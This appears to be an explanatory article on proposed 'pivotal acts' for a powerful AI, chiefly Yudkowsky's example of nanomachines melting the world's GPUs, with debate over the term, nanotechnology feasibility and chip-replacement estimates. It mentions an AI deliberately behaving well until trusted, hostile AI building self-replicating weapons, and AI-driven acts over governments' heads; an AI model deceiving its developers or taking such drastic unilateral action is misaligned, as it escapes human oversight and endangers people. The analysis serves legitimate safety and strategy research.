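# Melting GPUs and simulating researchers: proposed uses of a powerful AI to reduce existential risk

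## What a powerful AI would have to be used for

Several writers on AI safety have proposed tasks for a very capable AI, once a developer has one reliable enough to trust with them, that might keep some other AI from causing an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss of humanity's future. The best-known proposals are to destroy the chips that AI runs on, which would gain time, and to copy human researchers into computers and run them fast enough to finish the research that safe AI requires. Much of the vocabulary comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

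Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with at least roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from the engineering association IEEE, contrasts it with systems that translate or play games well but cannot apply what they have learned to other tasks, and notes that there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached it. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI. It depends on the number and speed of a developer's chips, which is why some of the proposals target chips.

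### Why one aligned AI is not enough

If one developer succeeds at alignment, every other developer still has its own chips, staff and reasons to continue, and any of them may build a misaligned AGI a year later. People who disagree about much else in AI safety share this premise. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who expects AI progress to be steep in places but continuous, wrote in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that success with a single human-level system "does not mean you have won". Kulveit worried that people could end up powerless and unable to follow events even if nearly every system did as its makers intended.

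Steven Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios good AGIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, resources may run short, and people may not trust even a well-behaved AGI with the access it would need. A commenter under *Continuity Assumptions* gave the example of a military that wants to protect its nuclear weapons systems from an intruding AI. It might have to give its own AI full control of those computers or hand over their source code, and armed forces are unlikely to do either. Byrnes thought that better cybersecurity and global coordination would probably not be enough, which left extreme measures such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI. These arguments rest on hypothetical scenarios, and nobody would need a drastic act if defence turned out to be easy.

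### MIRI's reasoning in 2017

The fullest statement of how an AI might end the danger appeared in a fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2017). Under the heading "Strategic background", MIRI worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have led there, until it reached something people could do now.

MIRI wanted a good long-run future. It thought that nobody could yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore need a stable period in which to improve its judgment and, among other things, solve alignment for fully autonomous AIs. That period cannot begin while some actor could still build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe. MIRI called this dangerous time the acute risk period. It has to end before humanity makes irreversible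 decisions about the far future, because those decisions would go badly under time pressure.

MIRI expected that somebody would need a risk-mitigating technology to end the acute risk period. In the appeal, it said that several plausible candidates existed but named none. It expected AGI to come before any other invention that could do the job, and thought that if anyone could use early AGI safely, a project could give it "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". MIRI called the system for those tasks a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period.

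MIRI set two more conditions for building that system. First, the project would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, along with tight security, closed research and a trustworthy chain of command. MIRI later explained to a reader that such a chain of command meant everyone in it would understand the danger, and non-technical managers could not interfere if the technical leaders had to delete the code or abandon the project. Second, the developers would need to know which problem each part of the system was solving. They would have to choose designs from the start that people can understand, because MIRI did not expect most approaches to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years. In 2017, MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions.

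In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger corrected two misreadings of this passage. The chain described how events would most likely have gone if they went well, but some readers took it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI was not trying to develop AGI, and its research addressed only the last link, the choice of designs. (People who knew MIRI still argue about whether it at some point also meant to build such a system itself, as in the discussion under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).) Other readers mistook "minimal aligned AGI" for "minimally aligned AGI", as though developers should do as little alignment work as they could get away with and then deploy.

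"Minimal" refers to the AI's capabilities. Developers should make alignment their first priority and also leave out any ability the task does not require, because each further ability they have to align adds difficulty and another place for something to go wrong. The system's safety should not depend on its weakness, and a good plan should work, or fail harmlessly, even if the AI turns out much smarter than its builders intended. A commenter asked Bensinger whether a team could knowingly run a flawed system at a small enough scale to stay safe. The answer was that a team relying heavily on this would already be in a very bad position. It is better to design a system that never searches for solutions to problems its operators do not want solved than one that searches and fails for lack of hardware. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, stated the same principle but added that leaving an ability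 out is harder than it looks, because a system can often derive a particular ability from more general ones.

### AGI that carries out tasks

MIRI wanted a task-directed AGI to do this work. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky was drafting background reading for the field, defines this as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. Its opposite is a "Sovereign", an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own. MIRI also wanted the AGI to be "minimal", a term that describes how capable it is rather than what kind of goal it has.

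Arbital gives several reasons why a task-directed AI may be easier to make safe. The AI can ask its operators questions before and during the work. It needs no more power than the task requires, and the task ends. Telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but it may be easier than describing everything that people value.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that the arrangement would help much. If people have to supply every objective, they have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical, and an AI that predicted their instructions would be far quicker. This drawback matters more for an AI that has to compete for years than for one that performs a single large task and stops. A participant in the 2025 discussion recalled that people at MIRI expected the first AGI to be so far ahead that even a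 limited and inefficient one would suffice, which would explain why Christiano's objection did not persuade them. Such an AGI would not suffice if it had many near-equals.

MIRI has since lost most of its hope in this approach. MIRI (2024) said its leaders had concluded in December 2020 that the 2017 research push had "largely failed", and announced that it would now work mainly toward an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It still wanted to end the acute risk period, but it no longer thought, as it had until shortly before, that alignment was a more promising way to do so than government action.

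### The definition of a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls an action on this scale a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, first written in 2015, reserves the term for actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Such an act either ensures a good outcome for humanity or drastically raises the chance of one.

Yudkowsky kept the definition narrow on purpose, and Arbital calls it a "guarded" term. The page gives the example of a funder who offers grants for AI safety. Applicants are tempted to write papers they know they can finish, say on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic vehicles. An applicant can link this to existential catastrophe by arguing that unemployment slows economic growth, which makes countries more hostile and so more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but so many other things also affect economic growth that the paper's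 effect on the final outcome is close to nothing. Arbital contrasts this with an AI that uploads fifty researchers and runs them at high speed. They would be the only uploads in the world, and their work could plausibly decide the outcome by itself.

A deck of cards illustrates the difference. Most cards are harmless, but a few are aces, which represent superintelligences, or AIs far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealer by 1 percent isn't pivotal either.

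Arbital's candidates are these:

- enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone alive without it
- using a task-directed AGI to upload humans and run them at speeds closer to an AI's
- using one to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage
- using one to design or deploy nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to any of the above

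Borderline cases include a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies and a gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120. Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, do not qualify because they would make no progress on the alignment problem. Of the four candidates, only the third directly stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. Enhanced or uploaded researchers would improve the odds of a good outcome, but the race to build AI would continue.

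"Pivotal" originally covered disasters as well, so an AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This left researchers without a precise word for winning moves. It also made questions such as how hard a pivotal act would be confusing, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021 an editor rewrote the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to limit the term to good events. Bad events on this scale are now called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant events" covers both kinds. Older discussions may still use "pivotal" in the broader sense.

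### The dispute over the term

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), LessWrong user Raemon complained that people had begun to apply the term "pivotal act" to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a second step that turns the extra time into a lasting good outcome. For example, a six-year delay is enough if some other plan will work provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. The commenter preferred acts that let people wait as long as they need, because forecasts that something very new will be ready within a fixed number of years are often wrong. Johannes Mayer objected to a different misreading in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), having found that many people took the term to mean a plan to have an AGI take over the world.

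Another participant in Raemon's discussion wanted to drop the term. This critic argued that it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and encourages people to invent heroic ones, though complex systems mostly don't become safe through heroic changes. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence that keep a failure from spreading. Firefighters may prevent a disaster in some scenarios, but most of the safety comes from these other measures. Kulveit made a similar case about AI in general. People who sort acts into "weak" and "pivotal", and systems into harmless and deadly, assume a sharp break, while Kulveit sees a steep but continuous change, with intermediate systems that give developers more than one try.

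Bensinger replied that nobody can tell from rules of thumb about complex systems whether AGI is the exception. He argued that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to a good future unless somebody deliberately takes a major action. The critic answered that developers might come to want much of what alignment involves for commercial reasons, because aligned systems work better, and that this commercial pressure could grow strong without any recognisable turning point.

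Raemon replied that people who dislike the concept should avoid it rather than water it down, because under a loose definition almost any useful work counts, including the paper on truck drivers, and nobody has to say how the acute risk period would end. Raemon added that plans that sound helpful may fail to end it, even when many are combined. The critic conceded that it is worth asking what safe end state a plan implies, but still held that small changes can add up.

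The narrow term is worth keeping for that question. The comparison with a power station also helps the critic less than it seems to, because a station's operator can install all those layers and no one has that role across the world's AI developers. But the definition does not show that a single act is the only solution. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), accepted that humanity needs a large change of course but objected to relying on one person, institution or AI for all of it.

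### Five questions for any proposal

Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, wrote in the 2025 discussion that the task-directed plan lacks good tasks. Testing this claim means asking the same questions about each candidate task.

1. What must the AI be able to do? The abilities a task requires largely determine how dangerous the AI is. As Arbital observes, it is trivial to build a perfectly safe "AI" that can do nothing pivotal, such as a rock with a sum painted on it. Yudkowsky has claimed that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning one within reach of an AI too weak to do great harm.

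2. What happens if the AI is slightly misaligned? With some tasks people can check the result before they rely on it. Others are over before anyone could notice a flaw.

3. Does the act stop other developers? If it does not, it has to produce something useful before one of them builds a dangerous system.

4. For how long? The answer matters only in relation to the work that has to fit into the time, and nobody knows how long alignment will take.

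5. Who would permit it? Arbital concedes that a task-directed AGI tempts its operators for as long as they use it. Wei Dai objected that MIRI's earlier plan for a Sovereign would have put world-altering power in the hands of a small group that most people, had they known, would not have trusted, and held that the objection applies to the task-directed plan too. An international ban on building such AI, which another participant in that discussion also counted as a pivotal act, would need the agreement of governments before it could begin.

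## Destroying the world's AI chips with nanomachines

Yudkowsky popularized the idea of melting the world's GPUs but has never recommended it. Most developers train and run large AI models on GPUs (graphics processing units). In this scenario, an AGI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, and its operators release them into the open air to find and melt every GPU on Earth. Rival developers would then lack the chips to build a dangerous AI, at least for a while.

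### The example and its disclaimers

Yudkowsky set out the example on 5 September 2021, in a typed conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less pessimistic about alignment. While they were discussing which AIs would be hard to align, Yudkowsky described a best case in which only a few developers have AGI for three months to two years. He said somebody would have to use that time to stop later developers. He thought this would take an AGI, because people could start today if they could do it by themselves, and he knew of no way they could.

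Every act he considered large enough lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public and still be taken seriously. He therefore talked about a stand-in that was powerful enough but that he could truthfully deny planning. It was to build "self-replicating open-air nanosystems" and use them only to melt GPUs. He said this would need so much alignment work that "we should do some other thing instead". He had in mind another act that was easier to align but just as far outside the Overton window, and he did not name it.

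In 2022 the example became "burn all GPUs", in point 6 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He called it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that the real act would need, and for the level of machine intelligence needed to carry it out. He added that if burning all GPUs were the smallest act that worked, it would be the right answer and he could not deny advocating it.

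Yudkowsky claims that an act slightly less demanding than melting all the GPUs would keep another developer from destroying the world six months or three years later, and he thinks that nothing much less demanding would. He also claims that aligning an AI to melt the GPUs would be harder than aligning one for the easiest act he can see, because machines operating in the open air have to handle so many conditions. Readers can't check this comparison, since they don't know what the easier act is.

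He asked people who summarise the 2021 conversation not to present any one remark as his main idea, because he chooses his arguments to address whatever the other person doubts. Readers who thought the GPU example was MIRI's plan made roughly this mistake.

### What the machines would have to do

The AGI would first have to design a machine, smaller than a human cell, that collects energy and material outdoors and copies itself. Nobody has built such a machine. *AGI Ruin* describes something similar as the weapon of a hostile AI: machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. Designing them would take far more skill in chemistry and engineering than any human team has. Most mistakes at this stage would do little harm, because most faulty designs do nothing and the operators could test prototypes in a sealed chamber. The greater danger would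 be approving a design that works but has a second function, which people who could not have invented the machine might easily overlook.

The machines then have to multiply to reach every data centre. Sixty doublings turn one machine into about 10¹⁸, a billion billion. If a copying fault changed a machine's behaviour only once in a billion copies, there would still be about a billion altered machines by the end, and more if the altered ones went on copying. A commenter on LessWrong expected the error correction to miss a mutation and the machines to start consuming something else. The designers could try to make every altered copy inert, but they would have to get this right without being able to inspect or recall the machines.

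The machines also have to distinguish AI chips from everything else. A gaming computer may hold a chip similar to a server's, and ordinary processors can do the same calculations more slowly. Critics of the example asked how a swarm would recognize a computer, and what it would do about a calculation spread over thousands of homes. One imagined a rule to destroy anything that performs more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, "except humans, of course" (some estimates put the human brain at about that level). The machines would wreck hospital scanners and cars if the definition were too broad, and miss a hidden cluster if it were too narrow. One large cluster may be enough to build the AI that the operation was meant to prevent.

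On their way to the chips, the machines would pass through lungs, drinking water and hospital wards. If contact with them killed one person in a million worldwide, about 8,000 people would die. A chip that melts in a running server can start a fire, and hospitals, banks and power companies rent computers in the same buildings as AI developers. To avoid such harm, the AI would need broad knowledge of which losses people would find unacceptable, and its operators could not list every case in advance. This is the main reason an AI would be so hard to align for this task.

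To keep new AI chips from appearing, the machines would also have to last for years and recognise chips designed after their release. They would need to stop when their operators tell them to. If the stop signal failed, people might never again be able to use AI chips, even for the alignment research that the delay was supposed to allow.

### Why the example tests alignment schemes

Yudkowsky mainly uses the example to test other people's proposals for aligning AI. He asks how a proposal would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many proposals fail this test because the system they describe is either too weak to do it or strong enough but no longer easy to align. For example, one scheme might have people check everything an AI writes before they use it. This may work well for a legal brief, but the people checking wouldn't be able to evaluate a blueprint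 for a self-replicating machine.

An AI that could destroy the world's AI chips with nanomachines could do almost any physical job. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that once the nanomachines can find and melt GPU farms safely, having them melt other things, or threatening to, is probably not much harder. He makes the same argument about the AI that designs them by comparing it to driving. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the skills are nearly the same and training on red cars produces both. A developer can try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Similarly, an AI that can design GPU-melting machines will be able to design lethal ones, so its safety has to come from its not doing so.

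Ngo doubted that the dangerous abilities and the useful ones were so close. He thought that a system trained mainly to predict things might understand the world better than people do and be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. GPT-3, then a leading language model, could do a range of reasoning tasks and showed little sign of having goals. Ngo also argued that human brains had hardly evolved for science, so an AI with Einstein's ability at science ought to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in a broad sense, but he expected people to overestimate the gap until they understood what the two skills have in common. He also thought GPT-3 supported his own view, because it was more general than even he had argued in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AIs to need separate training for many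 fields.

Language models have since become even more general, which supports Yudkowsky's view of abilities. They became agents largely because developers trained them to act, which fits Ngo's view that an AI's goals depend on how people make it. The GPU test depends only on the claim about abilities. Ngo's argument concerns whether an AI that could misuse the nanomachines would want to. If he is right, the system is easier to align than Yudkowsky thinks, though no less powerful.

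The AI must also pass this test without practising the real task. Developers normally correct an AI by running it, looking at what it does and training it again. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that this fails for an AI that can kill its operators, so developers must do all the correcting while the system is still too weak to be dangerous. A stronger system has new options, such as deliberately behaving well until its developers trust it. Developers also cannot let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and they do not get a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, "because people will notice". Good behaviour learned in safe practice therefore has to carry over to a much larger job under different conditions on the first attempt. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

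Operators could still partly rehearse the plan by releasing machines into a sealed hall full of old computers and counting what they destroy. This would catch many faults in how the machines recognize their targets and some in how they copy themselves. It would reveal little about faults that appear once in a billion copies, and nothing about how the AI would behave once it held power over the world's industry.

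Yudkowsky's standard is lower than people often assume. He would accept an AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He says that nearly all of the difficulty is in making it less than nearly certain that everyone dies, and that developers who managed this could get the risk below 5 percent with only slightly more effort.

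A writer on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, argued instead that if self-replicating machines are among the most hazardous things an AI could make, making them is a poor first job for the first AGI, which is likely to be worse aligned than its successors. In the writer's view, the operators should keep such an AI away from laboratories and spend the years this gains studying and improving it. This is good advice for a developer with no competitors, but in Yudkowsky's scenario somebody else builds a similar AI within two years and is less careful with it.

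Defenders of pivotal acts have described a more modest version of the engineering, in which the AGI thinks only about the physics of a small volume of space, produces a few complicated machines there, and ignores the rest of the world. Yudkowsky similarly told Ngo that designing nanosystems was lethally dangerous, but less so than having an AI write AI code or model human psychology in detail. The modest version covers the design of the machines but not their release, after which they would have to deal with people, some of whom would be trying to stop them.

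### Drexler's case and the experiments

The plan requires such machines to be possible, and the main case that they are comes from K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Drexler argued that factory methods would work on single molecules. Tiny belts, gears and arms would carry reactive molecules to exact positions and press them together, a process called mechanosynthesis, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide. Heat makes everything shake at that scale, so the parts would have to be very stiff, and he calculated that materials like diamond would be stiff enough to keep errors rare. One such factory could build another, so their number could double repeatedly. Drexler offered designs, calculations and a rough development path starting with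 proteins, but no working device.

Living cells are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because they are molecular machines that copy themselves. He expects artificial machines to outdo cells by as much as aeroplanes outdo birds. He argues that proteins rely on weak forces to help them fold into shape, while engineers could use strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, throughout. A physicist who simulates crystals objected that this underestimates biology. The backbone of a protein also consists of covalent bonds, and enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, work well because they are flexible. Stiffness may be one reason nobody has got diamond machines to work.

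Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, became Drexler's best-known critic. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that a molecular assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler replied that he had proposed no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) work without them. In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in 2003, Smalley answered that Drexler would then need something very much like an enzyme, which can steer many atoms at once. But enzymes work in water, he argued, so they could not make most of the hard materials Drexler wanted. Drexler's supporters still complain that Smalley made up an unworkable design and then refuted it. They are right about the fingers, but Smalley's question about steering was fair, and only experiments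 could settle it.

*“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes an attempt to build nanomachines. The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration from the early 2000s. They hoped to have basic mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and mass production by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

Much of their published work consists of simulations. In one, a tool tip carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface to deposit them there. Friction can't hold single atoms, so the tool has to bond to the pair and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand that is glued to each brick. The pair came away with the tool instead of staying on the surface in four out of five attempts with germanium in the tip, and in every attempt with silicon. Tools that touched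 each other were also liable to fuse. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

Only one experimental group joined the effort, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had been publicly sceptical of Drexler's ideas. The work began in 2008, and after ten months on diamond the group had a few images of the surface, too blurred to show whether an atom had landed where it should. The group moved to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and made a switch that a probe could flip by mechanical force alone. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s, and it never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

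Researchers have made more progress with other kinds of molecular machinery. Chemists have built four-wheeled "nanocars" that reach 300 nanometres an hour. At that speed, crossing the width of a finger would take about eight years. The designers of molecular lifts, muscles and axles won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A British team built a molecular arm that uses changes in acidity to pick up, move and release a cargo molecule. Another group used a robot made of folded DNA against tumours in mice. But each of these devices does only one thing, mostly in carefully controlled surroundings, and none of them makes another. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure atom by atom with a probe.

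titotal guessed that Drexler's factories were at least sixty years away at the pace of 2023, if they ever came. Enthusiasts have a poor record here. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

Machines that operate outdoors face further limits. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* raises physical objections to several ways in which self-replicating machines might improve on living cells. A nanomachine cannot melt material and shape it as a 3D printer does, because it cannot keep one part of itself much hotter than another. Nanomachines that need a rare element will run short of it as they multiply, just as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. The machines Yudkowsky imagines would avoid this problem if every part could be made from common elements, but nobody has a complete design that would show whether that is possible.

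### How much laboratory work an AI could skip

The history of the diamond project shows how far human researchers got, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to titotal that the relevant question is whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years. With no restriction on the material, both were about 95 percent confident that physics allows self-replicating machines more impressive than ordinary living things, though titotal did not know by how much. Kokotajlo thought diamond-like machines were about 80 percent likely to be possible in principle, while titotal put the chance at 10 percent at most. But Kokotajlo expected that an easier material would be used in practice. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance of somebody building a very powerful kind of nanofactory, and only about a 5 percent chance that it would be made of diamond-like material.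 The two also disagreed about how long the work would take.

titotal expected experiments to set the pace, since somebody has to order the parts, prepare the samples and find out why yesterday's attempt failed. An AI that relied on people for this would move at human speed, and a fully automated laboratory might itself take years to build. Kokotajlo thought that people who simply followed an AI's instructions could work much faster than they do now, and that a million superintelligences with a cooperative nation behind them could have an automated laboratory within a year or two.

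The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online discussion that an AI could not replace most of the experiments with calculation. With the most accurate methods for simulating the necessary reactions, computing time rises with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes 128 times as long. Faster methods scale with the third or fourth power, so doubling the system takes 8 or 16 times as long, but their errors are often larger than the energy differences that determine whether an atom stays in place. Researchers compensate by adjusting the faster methods to fit measurements, but they have hardly any measurements for diamond mechanosynthesis. The founder saw more scope for AI in designing larger rigid parts, for which simple mechanical models are accurate enough.

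Opponents replied that these are limits of present methods. A superintelligence might find better approximations or search only for the few designs that are easy to predict. Engineers already do something similar when they design working plumbing without being able to predict the turbulence in the pipes. One participant imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but no useful experiments and limited computing. He gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of designing the technology. The founder put the chance at zero and compared the problem to guessing how many fingers a stranger is holding up behind his back, where more time to think doesn't help. The main disagreement is whether the missing facts can be worked out from known physics and existing data or have to be measured.

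Yudkowsky answers such doubts by pointing to protein folding. He says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein folds. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near superintelligent, later did so for proteins in general. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a problem is beyond any AI. It is weaker evidence that an AI can do without a laboratory, because AlphaFold learned from a very large public collection of protein structures that researchers had determined by experiment over decades, and no such collection exists for diamond machinery.

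Protein design has since moved quickly. David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Baker for designing new proteins and the other two for AlphaFold. In 2025 Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed from scratch with AI, whose structures closely matched the intended ones. The same year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model trained on genomes to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses need the machinery of a living bacterium to copy themselves, so they are still very different from a device that runs on sunlight and finds chips. In both cases AI greatly narrowed the search, but people still had to make the candidates and test them. If self-replicating machines do arrive, proteins look like a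 far more promising route than diamond.

Most of this argument is about a hostile AI that has to work in secret. An aligned AI's operators could give it laboratories, staff and money, but it would face a deadline. Yudkowsky estimates that the leading developers would have between three months and two years before others catch up. If developing the nanomachines took five years of laboratory work, even with superhuman guidance, they would come too late, and the operators would first have to stop their rivals in some other way.

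### Keeping the chips from coming back

Several critics objected that melting the GPUs once would achieve little, because the chip factories would still be there and people would make more chips. Yudkowsky agrees that one-off destruction would achieve little. When somebody suggested destroying every chip factory on Earth, he answered that this would not be pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their algorithms so much that the old chips were enough. The other person disagreed, arguing that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Whether the delay would last close to ten years depends on how fast manufacturers could replace the chips.

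In Yudkowsky's own version, the machines melt all the GPU farms and then permanently prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. He wrote that this would count as pivotal because it would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to allow it again. Elsewhere he set the limit at four. A limit on clusters would avoid some collateral damage by sparing the graphics cards in home computers, but the machines would have to recognise a network, which is harder to define than a chip. Another commenter suggested machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate, and otherwise do almost nothing.

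Chip designers would respond to any of these. They could capture some of the machines, work out which features identify a forbidden chip, and design an AI processor without those features. To guard against this, the machines would have to destroy many more kinds of computer from the start, which would do much more harm to everyone else. Yudkowsky's side replied that operators with an AI this strong could make further moves too. No doubt they could, but the AI would then be in a contest with the world's engineers that has no fixed end. MIRI wanted a task-directed AGI partly because its task would be limited and would finish, and a permanent ban on chips gives up that advantage.

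The operators would also have to survive the response of governments, which would regard the act as an attack. In a discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a defender of the idea suggested that the AGI could first build machinery to move itself and its team to the Moon. A critic replied that "melt the GPUs" was a very misleading name for such a plan. The critic thought that anyone able to do all that safely could almost as easily set up a permanent security service against misaligned AI instead.

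The defender thought the security service would be much harder, because it would need an AI that could be trusted with a wide range of tasks and with knowledge of how people think. The critic partly agreed, provided that the team could retreat from the world and that its AI never had to model human beings. But someone would still have to solve alignment from the retreat, and the defender proposed using fast-running emulations of human brains to do it. To run them, the team on the Moon would need some of the most powerful computers ever built, while the nanomachines melted GPUs on Earth.

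## How long the loss of AI chips would delay a new system

If every AI chip in the world stopped working tomorrow, the delay to a dangerous AI would depend on how fast manufacturers could replace the chips and how far software improvements had reduced the computing such an AI would need by then. Researchers have estimated both rates, though they agree much more about chip production than about software progress.

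### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each can do per second at its peak, so a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many as an H100 counts as 2.3. Most of the underlying sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Some of the 20 million were not yet running because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

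The stock of AI chips tripled during 2025 and has grown a little more slowly since. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its growth at 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. When sales double at a steady rate for several years, the total stock also doubles at about that rate. If these rates held through 2026, the world now has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, and manufacturers made more than four fifths of them in the past two years.

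### If the factories survive

With a stock that doubles every nine months, factories are on course to make as many chips in the next nine months as the world already has. If somebody destroyed all existing chips and production kept growing as before, manufacturers would replace them in nine months. More generally, if the old stock was S and doubled every d months, the new stock t months after the destruction would be S × (2^(t/d) − 1), which reaches S when t = d.

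Meanwhile, researchers would find ways to train the same AI with less computing power. If the amount they need falls by a factor of three each year, a common estimate, developers could do as much six months after the destruction as they could before it.

The delay is shorter if the dangerous AI was still some way off. Suppose it requires as many chips as the world would otherwise have had a year after the destruction. The destroyed chips would have made up only about 40 percent of that total, so losing them delays the AI by a little over four months, even if software doesn't improve. If it requires as many chips as the world would have had after two years, the delay is about two months.

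A developer also doesn't need all the world's chips. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the growth rate above, factories were probably making around 10 million a quarter by late 2026, so two weeks of production would fill another Colossus 2. Installation adds some time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, but by the end of that year it needed only weeks. The buildings and their power supply would still be there if only the chips had melted.

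Several things could make the wait longer. Chip designers and factories use computers too, and might have lost some of them. The growth in production also depended on spending on AI chips and data centres, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI warned that rapid growth might not continue. Companies that had lost their chips would still owe the money they borrowed to buy them, and few would pay for replacements that might melt as well. But governments might buy them, particularly if they mistook the destruction for an attack by a rival. Unless neither investors nor governments would fund replacements, destroying the chips once would probably delay a new system by less than a year.

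### If the factories are lost too

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there about three and a half years later, at the end of 2024. If new factories took about as long, and the industry then resumed at its old volume and rate of growth, it would need another nine months to replace the lost chips, for a total of about four and a quarter years. Data centres would not add to this, because Epoch AI finds that even a very large one takes about two years to build.

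But TSMC had an intact industry to help it in Arizona. It could send engineers from its working factories in Taiwan and buy equipment from suppliers whose own computers worked. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes. In the mid-2020s, ASML delivered 40 to 50 of these machines a year, while the world's factories contained hundreds. Production would therefore probably restart well below its old level. If it restarted at a tenth of that level and then grew as quickly as before, replacing the stock would take about six years. If it grew by only 50% a year, replacing the stock would take more than seven and a half years.

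Better software would shorten the delay a great deal. If software efficiency tripled every year for three and a half years, developers could get the same result with about a fiftieth of the computing. Factories running at a tenth of their old level would supply that in two months, so the delay would be hardly longer than the time it takes to open the first new factory. This assumes that researchers could keep up their usual pace for more than three years without AI chips, which is doubtful.

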